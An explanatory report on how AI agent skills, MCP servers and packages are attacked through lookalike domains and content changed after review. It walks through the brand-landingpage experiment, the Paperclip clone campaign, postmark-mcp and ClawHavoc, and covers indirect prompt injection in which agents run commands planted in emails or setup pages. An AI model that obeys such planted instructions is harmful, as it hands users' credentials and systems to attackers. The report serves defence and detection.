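# Security of the external resources that AI agents fetch: lookalike domains and content changed after review

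## What do AI agents fetch from outside, and what does a review cover?

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as a shell (the program that runs typed commands), a browser or an email account. Examples are Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, and OpenClaw, an open-source agent that went viral in early 2026. The model reads a request, picks an action, reads the result and picks the next action. Much of what the agent needs for a task is not on the user's machine at the start, so the agent or its user downloads it from the internet. Some of this material is instructions that the agent then follows.

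A reviewer may approve such a resource, but the approval can still fail if the address belongs to someone other than it seems to, or if the content changes afterwards. Package managers and app stores have had both problems for years. Agents are newer, and most measurements of what they install come from 2026 preprints.

### What agents fetch

A skill is a folder of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025 and released it as an open standard that December. The only required file, SKILL.md, starts with a name and a description, followed by ordinary prose. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) includes a typical SKILL.md for PDF files. Its body contains instructions to run a bundled script, extract.py, on the user's document, and to download the document first if it is on the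 network. So even this harmless example brings in material that nobody saw when they read the skill.

An MCP server is a program, local or remote, that offers tools to an agent through the Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic introduced in late 2024. A calendar server, for example, might offer a tool for booking meetings. For each tool, the server sends a definition containing its name, description and input format. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) explains that the client software forwards the descriptions into the model's context, the text available to the model when it chooses an action.

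A package is reusable code from a public index such as PyPI (for Python) or npm (for JavaScript). The PDF script might need a PDF-reading library from PyPI. Installing a package can be enough to run code. ramimac.me's *Agent Skill Supply Chain Risks* points out that a package's post-install scripts start automatically, with the user's permissions.

An installation URL is an address from which the agent is to install software or read setup steps. The most direct form is a line such as `curl example.com/install.sh | bash`, which downloads a script and runs it before anyone can read it. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills*, searched 48,682 skills from ClawHub, the public registry for OpenClaw, and confirmed by hand that 445 (0.9%) have such a line in SKILL.md. They estimate that 910 skills have at least one risky install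 instruction, of this or another kind, in SKILL.md, while about 40 have one in a separate installer script. The agent's software does not run those installers by itself, whereas the model reads SKILL.md every time it uses the skill. A command in SKILL.md runs only if the model issues it, but a reviewer who checks only installer scripts will miss most of the risky instructions.

### Why text matters as much as code

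Software reviewers look for dangerous code, but a paragraph of English can have the same effect on an agent, because the model may follow instructions it finds in a web page, an email or a tool's output, even though the user never gave them. Researchers call this indirect prompt injection. Li, Wu and colleagues compare it with attacks on databases, which programmers can prevent by using parameterised queries. These send the command and the values through separate channels, so a value can never become a command. In a skill, however, the developer's instructions and the retrieved text go into the same context, with nothing to mark which is which.

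The agent then carries out the injected instruction with its own permissions. Li, Guo and colleagues describe a travel skill that has the agent copy a city name from incoming content into a command. An attacker sends a travel-approval email with a shell command in the destination field. The agent copies the field and the shell executes the attacker's command, even though nobody has tampered with the skill.

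They tried such attacks on 200 skills that their tools had flagged for possible coding flaws. The agent ran the planted command for 48.5% of the skills, nearly always in its own shell before the skill had started. The command reached a flaw in the skill's own code for only 5.0%. The agent used gpt-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and some of the planted texts included an explicit instruction to pass the field on unchanged, so the rate is a poor guide to how often a current agent would run a planted command. The difference between the two figures is more informative, because it shows that reviewing the skills' code would not have prevented most of these executions.

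The harm depends on where the skill runs. The same SKILL.md runs in a sandbox (an isolated environment) on Anthropic's Claude API, but with the user's full local privileges in Claude Code unless the user turns on one of its isolation modes.

### One skill from author to run

Suppose someone writing a PDF skill adds two lines. One installs a library from PyPI without naming a version, and the other sends the agent to docs.example.com for setup steps. At this stage, nobody has fetched anything, and nobody else has reviewed the lines.

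The author then uploads the folder to ClawHub. According to *Inside the Skill Market* (2026), ClawHub's checks consist of the online malware scanner VirusTotal, NVIDIA's skill scanner SkillSpector, and five questions that a language model judges, including whether the skill's purpose fits its capabilities and how it installs software. Accounts differ on how strict this review is. Li, Wu and colleagues write that the major marketplaces impose no mandatory security review, while OpenClaw's *How ClawHub Works* describes a registry that is open to publishing but has upload gates, automated checks, user reports and moderators. In either case, the upload contains the setup page's address and the library's name, but the page and library themselves are hosted elsewhere.

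Most skills listed on ClawHub show no visible sign of human review. Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, captured all 65,175 listings on 22 June 2026. Some automated review status appeared on 99.51% of them, but 77.86% had neither a star nor a comment, and a star does not prove that anyone opened the files. Of the skills whose text they could read, 85.06% matched a pattern for at least one sensitive capability, such as running shell commands or reaching the network. This measure is loose, because a web address alone can count as network access.

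Next, a user installs the skill, which copies its folder from ClawHub to the user's machine. The user may have read the description. *Authoring Agent Skills* (2026) recommends also reviewing SKILL.md, the scripts, the referenced resources and every external URL. A user who did this would have seen the setup page as it was that day. The approval covers more than the user read, a mismatch that Li, Wu and colleagues call the "consent gap". By agreeing to a description and some text, the user lets the skill do whatever the agent can do, in all later sessions. The approval also applies to the skill's identity, not to one version of its content.

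When the agent runs, its software loads the skill in stages. The name and description enter the context at startup. The agent reads the rest of SKILL.md when a request seems to call for it, and opens other files or runs scripts only as the instructions require. The model sees a script's output but not its source. The agent reads the setup page and installs whichever version of the library PyPI currently offers only at this stage. No reviewer has examined either in its current form, so the model is the first to read this version of the page, and it does so in order to act on it.

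A reviewer cannot always list these items in advance. *Versioned Transitive Dependency-Closure Binding and Operation-Time Effect Governance for Agent Skills* (2026) observes that a skill's full set of dependencies may not exist yet when a user finds the skill, or even when the agent activates it. Skills also have no standard place to declare dependencies. *Skills Are Not Islands* (2026) notes that references to packages, other skills and outside services may be scattered across the header, the prose and the scripts.

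The gap between what a reviewer sees and what an agent loads is even wider for MCP servers. Kraishan counted 21,643 servers and 72,606 version records in the official public registry in August 2026. None of the records contained a tool definition, because the registry's format has no place for one. Someone who reviews a registry entry therefore hasn't seen the tool definitions that will enter the model's context.

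### Name, address, content, behaviour

A reviewer who calls a skill safe may have checked any of four different things.

A skill's publisher chooses its name. ramimac.me warns that anyone can call a skill "official". Skill names carry no publisher prefix by default, so a malicious skill can take the name of a legitimate one. A registry may list the owner's account with the skill, as ClawHub does, but a user still has to determine who holds that account.

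The address is the location that a resource's name points to. In help.example.com, the registrable domain is example.com, the part that someone registers and controls. Its owner can put anything in front of it, so the same owner controls help.example.com and docs.example.com. But example-help.com is a separate domain that anyone could register, and example.com.attacker.example belongs to whoever registered attacker.example, even though it starts with a familiar name. On shared platforms, the registrable domain is less useful for identifying who controls the content. GitHub owns github.com, but the holder of the account named after the slash controls the files.

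The content is what the server at that address sends in response to a given request. Software can check whether two responses are identical by comparing their content hashes, which are short fingerprints that in practice differ if even one byte differs. Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) used hashes in *Context Matters* to remove identical copies from a collection of skills. A client can also use a hash to confirm that it received the bytes a reviewer saw. A match does not show that the bytes are safe, and the hash of a SKILL.md covers the link inside it but not the page that the link points to.

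Behaviour is what the agent does once it has the content, and it varies with the request, the model and the permissions. Xiong and Zhang distinguish what a skill declares, what the host software allows and what happens in an actual run. For example, a skill's author can use the allowed-tools field in SKILL.md to name the tools that the skill may use. Claude Code applies the field, but Anthropic's Agent SDK, a kit for building agents, does not read it, according to Li, Wu and colleagues. A reviewer who tests the skill in Claude Code therefore learns little about what it can access in an application built with the SDK.

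Each of the four has to be settled separately. The rightful owner of an address can serve altered content, and unchanged content can do harm when it is used with permissions the reviewer did not consider.

### Registries that host files and registries that link to them

Where a registry keeps its files partly determines how much name, address and content can diverge. ClawHub stores the files itself. Skills.sh, run by the web-hosting company Vercel, and SkillsDirectory mostly point to repositories on GitHub, where many developers publish code. Holzbauer and colleagues report how large all three registries were on the same day.

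| Registry | Where the command-line installer gets the files | Checks | Skills on 9 March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub | ClawHub | VirusTotal and a model-based scanner | 18,412 |
| Skills.sh | GitHub | Several outside scanners | 86,800 |
| SkillsDirectory | GitHub | Moderated submissions and rule-based scanning | 36,109 |

ClawHub has grown a great deal since then. Xiong and Zhang counted 65,175 listings on 22 June and 68,096 on 14 July. Estimates for March range from the 18,412 above to the 48,682 that Li, Guo and colleagues found in a public Git mirror of the registry. Xiong and Zhang reconstruct 33,399 for a cutoff later in March than the 18,412 count. Rapid growth explains part of the range, since 26,229 of the listings visible in June have a March creation date. The different sources may explain more of it. Percentages of ClawHub skills are therefore hard to interpret without the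 date and the total used to calculate them.

According to OpenClaw, each publication on ClawHub creates a new version record that nobody can alter. On Skills.sh, a command such as `npx skills add vercel-labs/agent-skills` fetches the files directly from GitHub. Publishers do not log in. Skills.sh adds a skill to its index when somebody installs it through the command-line program with usage reporting switched on. Vercel states in *About skills.sh* that partner firms audit every indexed skill and that the directory excludes those that fail every audit, but it offers no guarantee and advises users to read SKILL.md.

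When a marketplace only links to a skill's files, the listing can remain after the files are gone. When Holzbauer and colleagues tried to download the skills that marketplaces listed, 21,800 were no longer in the linked repositories. They also found 121 skills that led to seven abandoned repositories whose names a stranger could have claimed. Hosting the files directly lowers that risk, but a hosted SKILL.md can still contain an installation URL that leads outside the registry, and the next version of a skill can differ from the one on record.

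### Between the check and the use

All these cases share a weakness that security researchers have long called the gap between time of check and time of use. A program checks something, then later uses it as though it could not have changed. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) labels one group of such faults "checked once, trusted forever". The group includes skill packages whose signature the software checks at installation and then relies on at every use without checking again.

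When a skill links to a setup page on the web, the agent fetches the page again on each run, so its content may differ from what was reviewed. If the page changes between a review on Monday and a run on Thursday, the link in SKILL.md still looks the same. Before the agent acts on the page, a check needs to establish whose address it is and whether the content is still what was reviewed.

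## Which attacks and demonstrations are documented?

In June 2026 the security firm AIR published an experiment in which both checks failed for the same link. AIR's skill linked to a domain that looked like Google's but belonged to AIR, and AIR rewrote the page after scanners had passed the skill. Attackers had already used similar methods against real users, and a larger campaign followed in July.

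### The brand-landingpage experiment

AIR's skill, brand-landingpage, asks a user questions about a product and then designs a web page for it with Stitch, a Google design tool. The Hacker News, a security news site, describes how AIR spread the skill.

To make its skill, brand-landingpage, look trustworthy, AIR first submitted it to a well-known GitHub collection with about 36,000 stars and 156 skills. The maintainers merged it after a few days. GitHub users can star repositories they like, and many people read a high star count as a recommendation. Stars apply to a whole repository, so brand-landingpage appeared with tens of thousands of stars from people who had never seen it. Its registry listing, Skills.sh's *brand-landingpage* (2026), identifies the collection as wshobson/agents and shows 37,600 stars in July.

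AIR then ran an Instagram advertisement for marketers, salespeople and designers. SKILL.md describes a user who understands APIs and HTML. The people who saw the advertisement were probably less likely than such a user to open the file or notice anything odd in it.

The attack relied on the setup step in SKILL.md, which required a working Stitch connection before the agent started the interview. If the Stitch SDK (a code library for using the tool) was missing, the agent was to install it by following the documentation at stitch-design.ai. AIR controlled that domain, while Google's tool is at stitch.withgoogle.com. At first the link led to the genuine Stitch documentation, so a reviewer who opened it would have found correct instructions. When AIR tested the skill against scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA and the ones built into Skills.sh, all of them marked it safe.

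Once many people had installed the skill, AIR replaced the page with one that instructed agents to download and run a script. The script only sent the user's email address to AIR, but a hostile operator could have used the same method to read any files or reach any internal company systems the agent had access to. AIR did not need to change SKILL.md, so checking the file's content hash would not have revealed the replacement.

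### What the scanners recorded

The Hacker News attributes the clean results to the scanners' having examined only the submitted files, which did not include the setup page. The audit pages on Skills.sh complicate that explanation. Gen Agent Trust Hub's *brand-landingpage* (2026) is an outside scanner's report on a stand-alone copy of the skill. The report is dated 23 April, before the copy in the popular collection appeared on Skills.sh. It lists the full stitch-design.ai address, calls this "the vendor's domain", describes the installation as standard setup and rates the skill safe.

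This scanner did find the link, but attributed it to the wrong owner. The attribution was already false on the day of the audit, when the page still held Google's documentation, so reading the page would not have exposed the problem, but checking who controlled the domain might have. The report gives no reason for the attribution, which may have been based only on the product's name in the domain.

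A second audit by Gen Agent Trust Hub, dated 2 May, covers the copy in the popular collection. It mentions that the agent should install the Stitch SDK if it is missing, but gives no address. The April report says the skill defends against injected instructions with a confirmation step and repeated user approval, while the May report lists both kinds of safeguard as absent. The copies may have been worded differently, but both audits rated the skill "safe".

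ClawHub's review of a nearly identical skill was more cautious. Its scan found that SKILL.md expected an access key and an SDK that the registry entry did not declare, and ClawHub advised users to proceed only if they trusted the source. The text of that skill, which the website Implexa reproduces in *brand-landingpage*, has the same name as AIR's, but there is no evidence that AIR uploaded it. Users could also have seen that Tessl, a service that reviews the quality of skills, passed the copy in the popular collection on all 16 validation checks. Those checks test whether a skill has the correct format, so the score does not show who owns the setup page.

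### Did AIR reach 26,000 agents?

AIR says that it reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts. It counted them from the email addresses that the script sent back, and only AIR has that data. The firm also has a product to sell. In its funding announcement, AIR offers to vet the add-ons that a company's agents use and describes its marketplace of certified ones. The Hacker News warns that AIR's write-up ends with a pitch for the marketplace. Two other sources repeat the figure without measuring it independently: *Partnering with Air*, by AIR's investor Sequoia Capital, and The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*, which raises the same doubts as The Hacker News.

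The closest thing to an outside check is the install counter on Skills.sh, which stood at 27,500 in July 2026. However, the counter records installs. One person can install a skill several times, and an installed skill may never run. AIR's script ran only if an agent used the skill after the swap, did not already have the SDK, followed the new page and executed the script. If 26,000 of the 27,500 installs had met all four conditions, the rate would be about 95%, which is hard to believe.

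The counter can also be too low, because some users copy a skill directly from GitHub or switch off usage reporting. Outsiders may be able to inflate such counters. According to FAUN.dev's *Skill Issues*, researchers at Orca Security found that they could do this without logging in to a marketplace for coding-agent skills. The listing makes it plausible that the skill spread widely, but is not enough to confirm the number of agents.

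The method is better supported than the number. Stored pages independently show that the skill was in the popular collection, that a copy of it linked to stitch-design.ai, and that a scanner twice rated it safe. The firm Trail of Bits had also got past several of the same scanners three weeks before AIR published. The evidence for the page swap and what happened afterwards is AIR's own account.

### Cloned skills that turned malicious after six days

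An attacker also succeeded with real malware by starting with clean content and changing it later. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* reconstructs the July 2026 campaign from repository histories, archived registry pages and test runs of the skills.

Its main target was users of Paperclip, a popular AI tool whose makers publish on GitHub as paperclipai. On 2 July the attacker created a GitHub organisation called getpaperclipai and registered a .com domain that spelled "getpaperclip" with an extra p. The attacker then copied the entire Paperclip repository, including its skills. Skills.sh showed the first installs on 5 July, when the skill files were still unchanged copies of the originals. A reviewer who compared the two sets that day would have found only a different account name.

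On 11 July the attacker added the same setup document to seven places in the repository. The document instructed agents to download a program from the lookalike domain and run it. The program searched the machine for passwords and access keys and sent what it found to the attacker. On a Mac or Linux computer it checked 127 locations, including those that store cloud credentials and the settings of AI coding tools. The same day, the family reached eighth place on the registry's trending list, with 46,600 installs across six skills.

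The main skill files still described ordinary tasks. The attacker put the dangerous command in a secondary setup document that an agent would open only when it needed to install or start Paperclip. Several other skills referred the agent to the skill that used this document, so a reviewer could read one of them in full without seeing the command. The document also presented the attacker's copy as the only supported way to install Paperclip and warned agents not to use the genuine npm package.

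The same attacker had much less success on PyPI. A package uploaded there on 13 July imitated another AI tool, Browser Use, and defenders identified it in under two hours. On 20 July they caught a second package, which imitated Paperclip, within an hour. The skills, by contrast, stayed on Skills.sh for three weeks after they became malicious. Vercel and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, removed them by 2 August, within 12 hours of hearing from Zenity.

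This is one attacker's experience on two registries, so it does not establish how fast either one usually reacts. Still, the difference is large, and it may be due to how Skills.sh works. Defenders can inspect a new PyPI package when it is uploaded. The Paperclip skills changed inside a GitHub repository that Skills.sh already listed, so the attacker did not have to submit anything new.

By the time of the removal, the install counters for the whole family totaled more than 1.7 million. Zenity stresses that this is not the number of people. The total combines skills that shared a repository and referred to one another, so one user could account for several installs. An install also does not mean that the agent opened the setup document. The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* repeats this caveat in its coverage of Zenity's presentation at the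 Black Hat security conference. The number of victims is unknown.

Outside reports confirm part of the case. Amazon Inspector (Amazon's scanning service) and the researcher Kamil Mańkowski reported the first PyPI package as malware, and Mańkowski also reported the second. Zenity found that both packages sent stolen data to the same lookalike domain as the skills. The removals stopped new downloads, but as TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* points out, users still have to delete the copies they installed.

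### One added line in an email tool

Ten months earlier, attackers had targeted users of MCP servers by publishing harmless code first. Postmark, a service for sending email from software, publishes an MCP server on GitHub that lets agents send email. Someone else copied the server's code to npm under the same name, postmark-mcp.

The security firm Koi reports that fifteen versions of the npm package worked as expected. Version 1.0.16 then added one line of code that made the package's developer a hidden recipient of every email the agent sent, such as invoices or password resets. The tool still sent each message and reported success, which gave the agent no sign of the copying. The Hacker News (2025) dates the malicious version to 17 September 2025.

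The postmark-mcp case is the best confirmed of the cases. Postmark states that it had not published its MCP server on npm, and that the package impersonating it copied users' emails to an outside server. *postmark-mcp*, the package's entry in Spectra Assure Community's public database of software risks, lists malware reports from Koi, the security firms Snyk and ReversingLabs, and the Open Source Security Foundation.

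Koi writes that a tool can be legitimate for months before it turns malicious, but it is less certain that this happened with postmark-mcp. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) gives the upload date as 15 September, two days before the malicious version. If that date is correct, the fifteen clean versions made the package look mature when it had almost no history. A publisher can release many versions in an afternoon, so users who judge a package's age by its version number can be misled.

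Koi's estimate of 3,000 to 15,000 stolen emails a day is also weak. Koi starts from 1,500 downloads a week, assumes that 20% are in active use, treats those as 300 organisations and assumes that each sends 10 to 50 emails a day. Koi itself presents the calculation as guesswork. Paubox's *Malicious MCP server found in fake 'Postmark-MCP' package* gives a total of 1,643 downloads, and a download does not show that any organisation sent email through the package.

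The developer deleted the package from npm after Koi made contact, but installed copies kept forwarding email. Pinning an earlier version would have kept out the added line, but the user would still have been running an impostor's code with the same access to email.

### Fake installation pages and prerequisites

Some attackers do not need to change anything later, because they keep the harmful program outside the skill from the start and present it as a prerequisite that the user has to install.

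In early February 2026, Koi (2026) audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and classified 341 as malicious. It attributed 335 of them to one campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. An OpenClaw agent did much of the searching, and the researcher Oren Yomtov validated every finding.

A typical ClawHavoc skill offered an ordinary function, such as summarizing YouTube videos, and had professional-looking documentation. Its "Prerequisites" section listed a supposedly required helper program. Windows users were told to download a password-protected archive, whose contents antivirus software cannot inspect. Mac users were told to copy a script from a code-sharing site and paste it into their terminal. The script installed Atomic Stealer, malware that takes passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. Criminals rent it for $500 to $1,000 a month.

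The script also displayed the address of a supposed installer, but the download came from a different address. In three other skills, the displayed address was a genuine one on Apple's domain, unrelated to the download. A user or scanner that looked only for a familiar domain in the command would have found one.

Koi also found nearly thirty skills whose names imitated ClawHub's own command-line program, such as clawhubb and cllawhub. Others posed as automatic updaters or Google Workspace tools, and the largest group, 111 skills, offered cryptocurrency tools. OpenSourceMalware, which documents the campaign separately, says the bait was fake command-line tools for OpenClaw and attributes almost 7,000 downloads to a single publisher's skills.

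Two of the skills Koi found performed real searches of a betting market, but their search function also contacted the attacker's server and ran whatever command came back. Neither skill had an installation page. When Koi queried the server, it returned a command that would give the attacker live control of the machine. The attacker could change that command at any time without editing the skill, just as AIR could change its setup page.

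An attacker can also rely on a similar name alone, without a fake page. OSV's *MAL-2026-5481* (2026), a record in a public database of vulnerabilities and malicious packages, describes an npm package called mcp-server-postgres. The official server for the Postgres database has a similar name with a publisher's prefix. A user or agent that leaves out the prefix gets the malicious package, which runs code during installation and sends out the machine's name.

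ClawHavoc's instructions for Mac users required a person to visit a page and paste text into a terminal. AIR's page and the false Paperclip setup guide were written for an agent, which can read and execute the steps in one session, so the user may never see the page.

### How much of ClawHub was malicious?

The 341 malicious skills that Koi counted made up 11.9% of the ClawHub registry. By 16 February, Koi's count had risen to 824, but the registry had grown to over 10,700 skills, so the malicious share had fallen to just under 8%.

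Other firms reported very different shares of malicious skills. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, cites a Bitdefender estimate of about 17% for the skills it analysed from the platform's first weeks. Snyk confirmed 76 malicious skills among 3,984, or 1.9%. The firms examined different sets of skills and applied their own definitions, so the percentages do not form a trend. All of them sell security products. But Unit 42 notes that Trend Micro separately found skills that distributed Atomic Stealer, so Koi's report is not the only evidence of real malware on ClawHub in early 2026.

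For all four main cases, outside evidence is stronger for the method than for the number of people affected.

| Case | False identity | Change after review | Main report | Independent confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| brand-landingpage (spring 2026) | Google as the owner of the setup page, with stars borrowed from a popular collection | AIR replaced the page behind the link | AIR, as described by The Hacker News | Skills.sh pages confirm the listing, the link in a stand-alone copy and two safe ratings. The page swap and the 26,000 agents rest on AIR's account |
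| Paperclip skills (July 2026) | The makers of Paperclip | The attacker added a malicious setup document six days after the first recorded installs | Zenity Labs | Amazon Inspector and Mańkowski reported related PyPI malware, and Vercel and Microsoft removed the skills. The number of victims is unknown |
| postmark-mcp (September 2025) | Postmark as the publisher | Version 1.0.16 added a hidden email recipient | Koi | Postmark confirms the impersonation and the copying of emails, and other security groups reported malware. The number of stolen emails is a guess |
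| ClawHavoc (early 2026) | Useful skills and required helper programs | None needed, since the harmful download was there from the start | Koi | OpenSourceMalware and Trend Micro found malicious skills on ClawHub. Estimates of their share differ widely |

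## How do lookalike domains work, and who notices them?

The domain in the Paperclip campaign had one extra letter. AIR's domain, stitch-design.ai, had no misspelling, yet a scanner misidentified it as the vendor's. Anyone can register an unclaimed domain, usually without showing any connection to the company or product in its name. Software can find a misspelling by comparing letters, but it needs other information to identify a domain's owner.

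### Reading a host name from the right

The host name is the part of a web address after `https://` and before the next slash, question mark or hash sign. The registrable domain is the ending of the host name, such as com or the two-part co.uk, plus the label directly to its left. Anything further left is a subdomain.

*Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026), a study of the security questions people ask chatbots, includes a question about paypal.com.loginasdfhk.com. The registrable domain there is loginasdfhk.com, not paypal.com, because loginasdfhk is the label right before the final .com. In login.paypal.com, that label is paypal, so the registrable domain is paypal.com.

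The text after the host name is just as easy to make up. *Comprehensive List of User Deception Techniques in Emails* (2026) describes links that start with `https://malicious-page.com/redirection-to/` and continue with the full address of a trusted site. A reader may think the link redirects to the trusted site, but the owner of malicious-page.com controls what the visitor gets. *Web Fraud Attacks Against LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (Kong, Peng and colleagues, 2025) points out that an attacker can also add a made-up parameter after a question mark, such as "this-is-an-official-link", and the page will still load.

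### The kinds of lookalike

Suppose a software maker called Northlake has its website at northlake.example. The endings .example and .test are reserved for tests and illustrations, so nobody can register the names in this table.

| Kind | Invented address | Registrable domain |
|---|---|---|
| Misspelling (typosquatting) | nortlhake.example | nortlhake.example |
| Similar character from another alphabet (homograph) | nоrthlake.example, with a Cyrillic о | nоrthlake.example, with a Cyrillic о |
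| Added words (combosquatting) | northlake-setup.example | northlake-setup.example |
| Another ending | northlake.test | northlake.test |
| Brand in a subdomain | northlake.example.files.test | files.test |
| Brand in the path | files.test/northlake.example/setup | files.test |

An attacker who puts the brand in a subdomain or path can use any domain, and can imitate many brands with the same one. The other kinds of lookalike need a new domain registration for each name, which gives defenders a record to look for. Attackers also combine different kinds. The Paperclip domain, for example, had both the extra p and "get" in front of the product's name.

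### Names in registries

Attackers imitate the names of packages and MCP servers much as they imitate domains. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) describes typosquatted packages as having names one or two edits away from a real package's name, to catch people who mistype an install command. Names that a model invents are a separate problem because they don't depend on a typing error.

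Adding words to a name is especially easy with MCP servers because developers have no fixed way to name them. Some end the name with -mcp, as in firecrawl-mcp, a server for the web-scraping service Firecrawl, and others start it with mcp-server. Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem*, describe an attack they call affix-squatting, in which someone imitates a package called package-mcp by publishing package-mcp-server, a name that a spelling check would not flag.

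Li and Gao collected 67,057 server listings from six registries in June and July 2025. On npm they found 408 groups of MCP packages whose names differed only in such prefixes and suffixes. In 80.6% of the groups, or about 329, the packages had different maintainers, so a user could easily pick the wrong one. Different people may write connectors for the same service for honest reasons, and Li and Gao do not report how many of these packages were hostile.

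UpGuard (2026), a security firm that sells monitoring for brand impersonation, searched MCP registries for 43 brand names taken from verified servers. It found between 3 and 15 unverified servers for every official one, and these unverified servers made up 10–16% of the servers in the registries it studied. UpGuard calls them lookalikes, although many may be community projects that use the brand's name to describe what they connect to. For example, it found nine HubSpot servers with active users, only one of which HubSpot provided.

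UpGuard also found misspelled server names among 18,000 Claude Code settings files from public GitHub repositories, although most of the variants differed only in capitalization. It treats the misspellings as evidence that typosquatting would work. The data don't establish this, because a command or web address in the configuration determines which server the client uses, so a typo in the server's name need not lead to a different server.

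Capital letters can still cause confusion. If a registry treats HubSpot and hubspot as different names, two publishers can each register one. If the user's software ignores capitalization, it may treat the two servers as the same.

An impostor can also copy a name exactly. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to the protocol, describes an attacker who registers a hostile server as github-mcp-server in a registry that does not check identities. GitHub's own server has the same name, so comparing names would not expose the impostor. *MCP-38* recommends that registries reserve the names of popular servers and tie each server's identity to a cryptographic key.

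Identical tool names can lead an agent to run the wrong tool even after a user has installed the right server. Li and Gao connected the programming tool Cursor to two servers that each offered a tool called send_email. The model chose the tool from one server, but Cursor ran the tool from whichever server came first in its configuration file. Cursor acknowledged the behaviour and classified it as a functional issue.

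### How software finds lookalikes

Defenders usually start with a list of names to protect. A program such as dnstwist generates variants of each name, for example by dropping, doubling or swapping letters, and checks which ones exist. If letters, digits and hyphens are allowed, about 700 strings are one edit away from a nine-letter name such as northlake, few enough to check them all, but more than 200,000 are two edits away. Other domain endings are also easy to try. Mashood and Nabeel (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason About Brand Ownership?*, combined each brand name with 293 common endings. Added words are harder to cover because an attacker can use any word.

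A program can also work in the other direction, starting from a name it finds in a skill and measuring how close it is to each protected name. The usual measure is edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into the other. Let D(i, j) be the distance between the first i characters of one string and the first j characters of the other. The program fills in a table with the rule

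D(i, j) = min( D(i−1, j) + 1, D(i, j−1) + 1, D(i−1, j−1) + c )

where c is 0 if the two current characters match and 1 if they differ. It starts with D(i, 0) = i and D(0, j) = j, and the last cell of the table contains the answer.

By this measure, withgoggle.com is one edit from withgoogle.com, the domain Google uses for Stitch, so a program with a limit of one would flag it. Swapping neighbouring letters, as in tdqm for the Python library tqdm, counts as two edits unless the program treats a swap as one. A higher limit catches more misspellings but also flags more legitimate names, especially short ones. The names npm and nvm, both well-known tools for JavaScript developers, are only one edit apart. A low limit misses googlegoogle.com, one of the lookalikes Kong, Peng and colleagues tested, because it is six insertions from google.com.

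A Cyrillic о and a Latin o look the same to a person, but edit distance counts swapping one for the other as an ordinary substitution. Detection software therefore replaces each character with a standard one that looks the same before it compares names. If this turns nоrthlake into northlake, the software has found a name that most people could not tell from the original. Names in registries need similar treatment for capitals, hyphens and underscores.

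Defenders can find new domains in certificate-transparency logs. A website needs a certificate to offer encrypted connections that browsers accept, and the organisations that issue certificates record them in these public logs. Mashood and Nabeel searched the logs for domains with a brand's name directly before the ending. A defender who watches the logs may see a lookalike before anyone receives a link to it. However, the logs do not contain URL paths, and a certificate that covers all subdomains of a domain does not list them individually.

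The age of a domain is another clue. WHOIS, a lookup service for registration records, shows when a domain was registered and sometimes who owns it. The Paperclip attacker's domain was nine days old when its address appeared in the skills, which would have been a good reason to look more closely. But age is not a reliable test, because honest projects also start with new domains and malicious domains can be old. Mashood and Nabeel cite 2017 research by Kintis and colleagues, which found that nearly 60% of abusive combosquatting domains lasted more than 1,000 days.

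### Why resemblance does not settle ownership

None of the comparisons above would have linked stitch-design.ai to Google's domain. Turning "stitch-design" into "withgoogle" takes ten edits, as many as "withgoogle" has letters. Replacing similar characters makes no difference because both names use ordinary Latin letters. A search for "stitch" would find AIR's domain, but also many unrelated ones, because "stitch" is a common English word. Google's genuine domain, withgoogle.com, arguably looks more like an imitation than AIR's does, because it adds a word to a famous brand.

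A reviewer needed to know whether Google owned stitch-design.ai. One way to check is to use a list of each brand's official domains. AIR's domain would not have been on an accurate list for Google, but a domain's absence from the list does not prove that it is hostile.

Companies own many domains that look like imitations. Mashood and Nabeel give google2.com and google-web.com as examples of domains that Google owns. Brands register names like these to keep attackers from using them. They also register separate domains for products and campaigns, such as microsoft365.com and paypal-prepaid.com. Small software projects often keep their code on GitHub and their documentation on a separate domain. A checker that blocks every domain not on its list will block many legitimate setup pages.

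Listing the domains a brand owns is also difficult, because no public register records them all. Mashood and Nabeel combined WHOIS records for popular websites with company databases, web searches, generated misspellings, other domain endings and certificate logs. Where a privacy service hid the owner's name, they relied on the registrar, the company through which the owner had registered the domain. Some registrars specialise in protecting large brands, so the use of one suggests that a domain is genuine, but it does not identify the owner.

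### Can language models judge a domain when asked?

A language model may have learned from its training data which domains belong to which companies. Mashood and Nabeel tested this on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash. For each of 36 frequently imitated brands, they used up to 50 domains that the brand owned and up to 50 that it did not.

When Mashood and Nabeel asked which brand a domain was associated with, the best model answered correctly from memory 89% of the time. The models did much worse when asked whether the brand owned the domain. Without tools, they nearly always answered no, and even the least cautious model recognised only 26% of the domains the brands owned.

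Access to WHOIS records helped a great deal in judging whether a brand owned a domain. With WHOIS and web search, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrongly attributed to a brand only one of the 1,795 domains that the brands did not own, but it still rejected 295 of the 1,498 that they did. Web search alone gave mixed results, partly because the search tool often failed.

The benefit of WHOIS is probably overstated, because Mashood and Nabeel also used WHOIS to decide which domains belonged to each brand, so a model given the same records could partly reproduce their labels. The domains that didn't belong to a brand were mostly generated variants of its name, along with some very popular websites. A domain like stitch-design.ai, which contains a product's name but not the company's, may be harder to reject.

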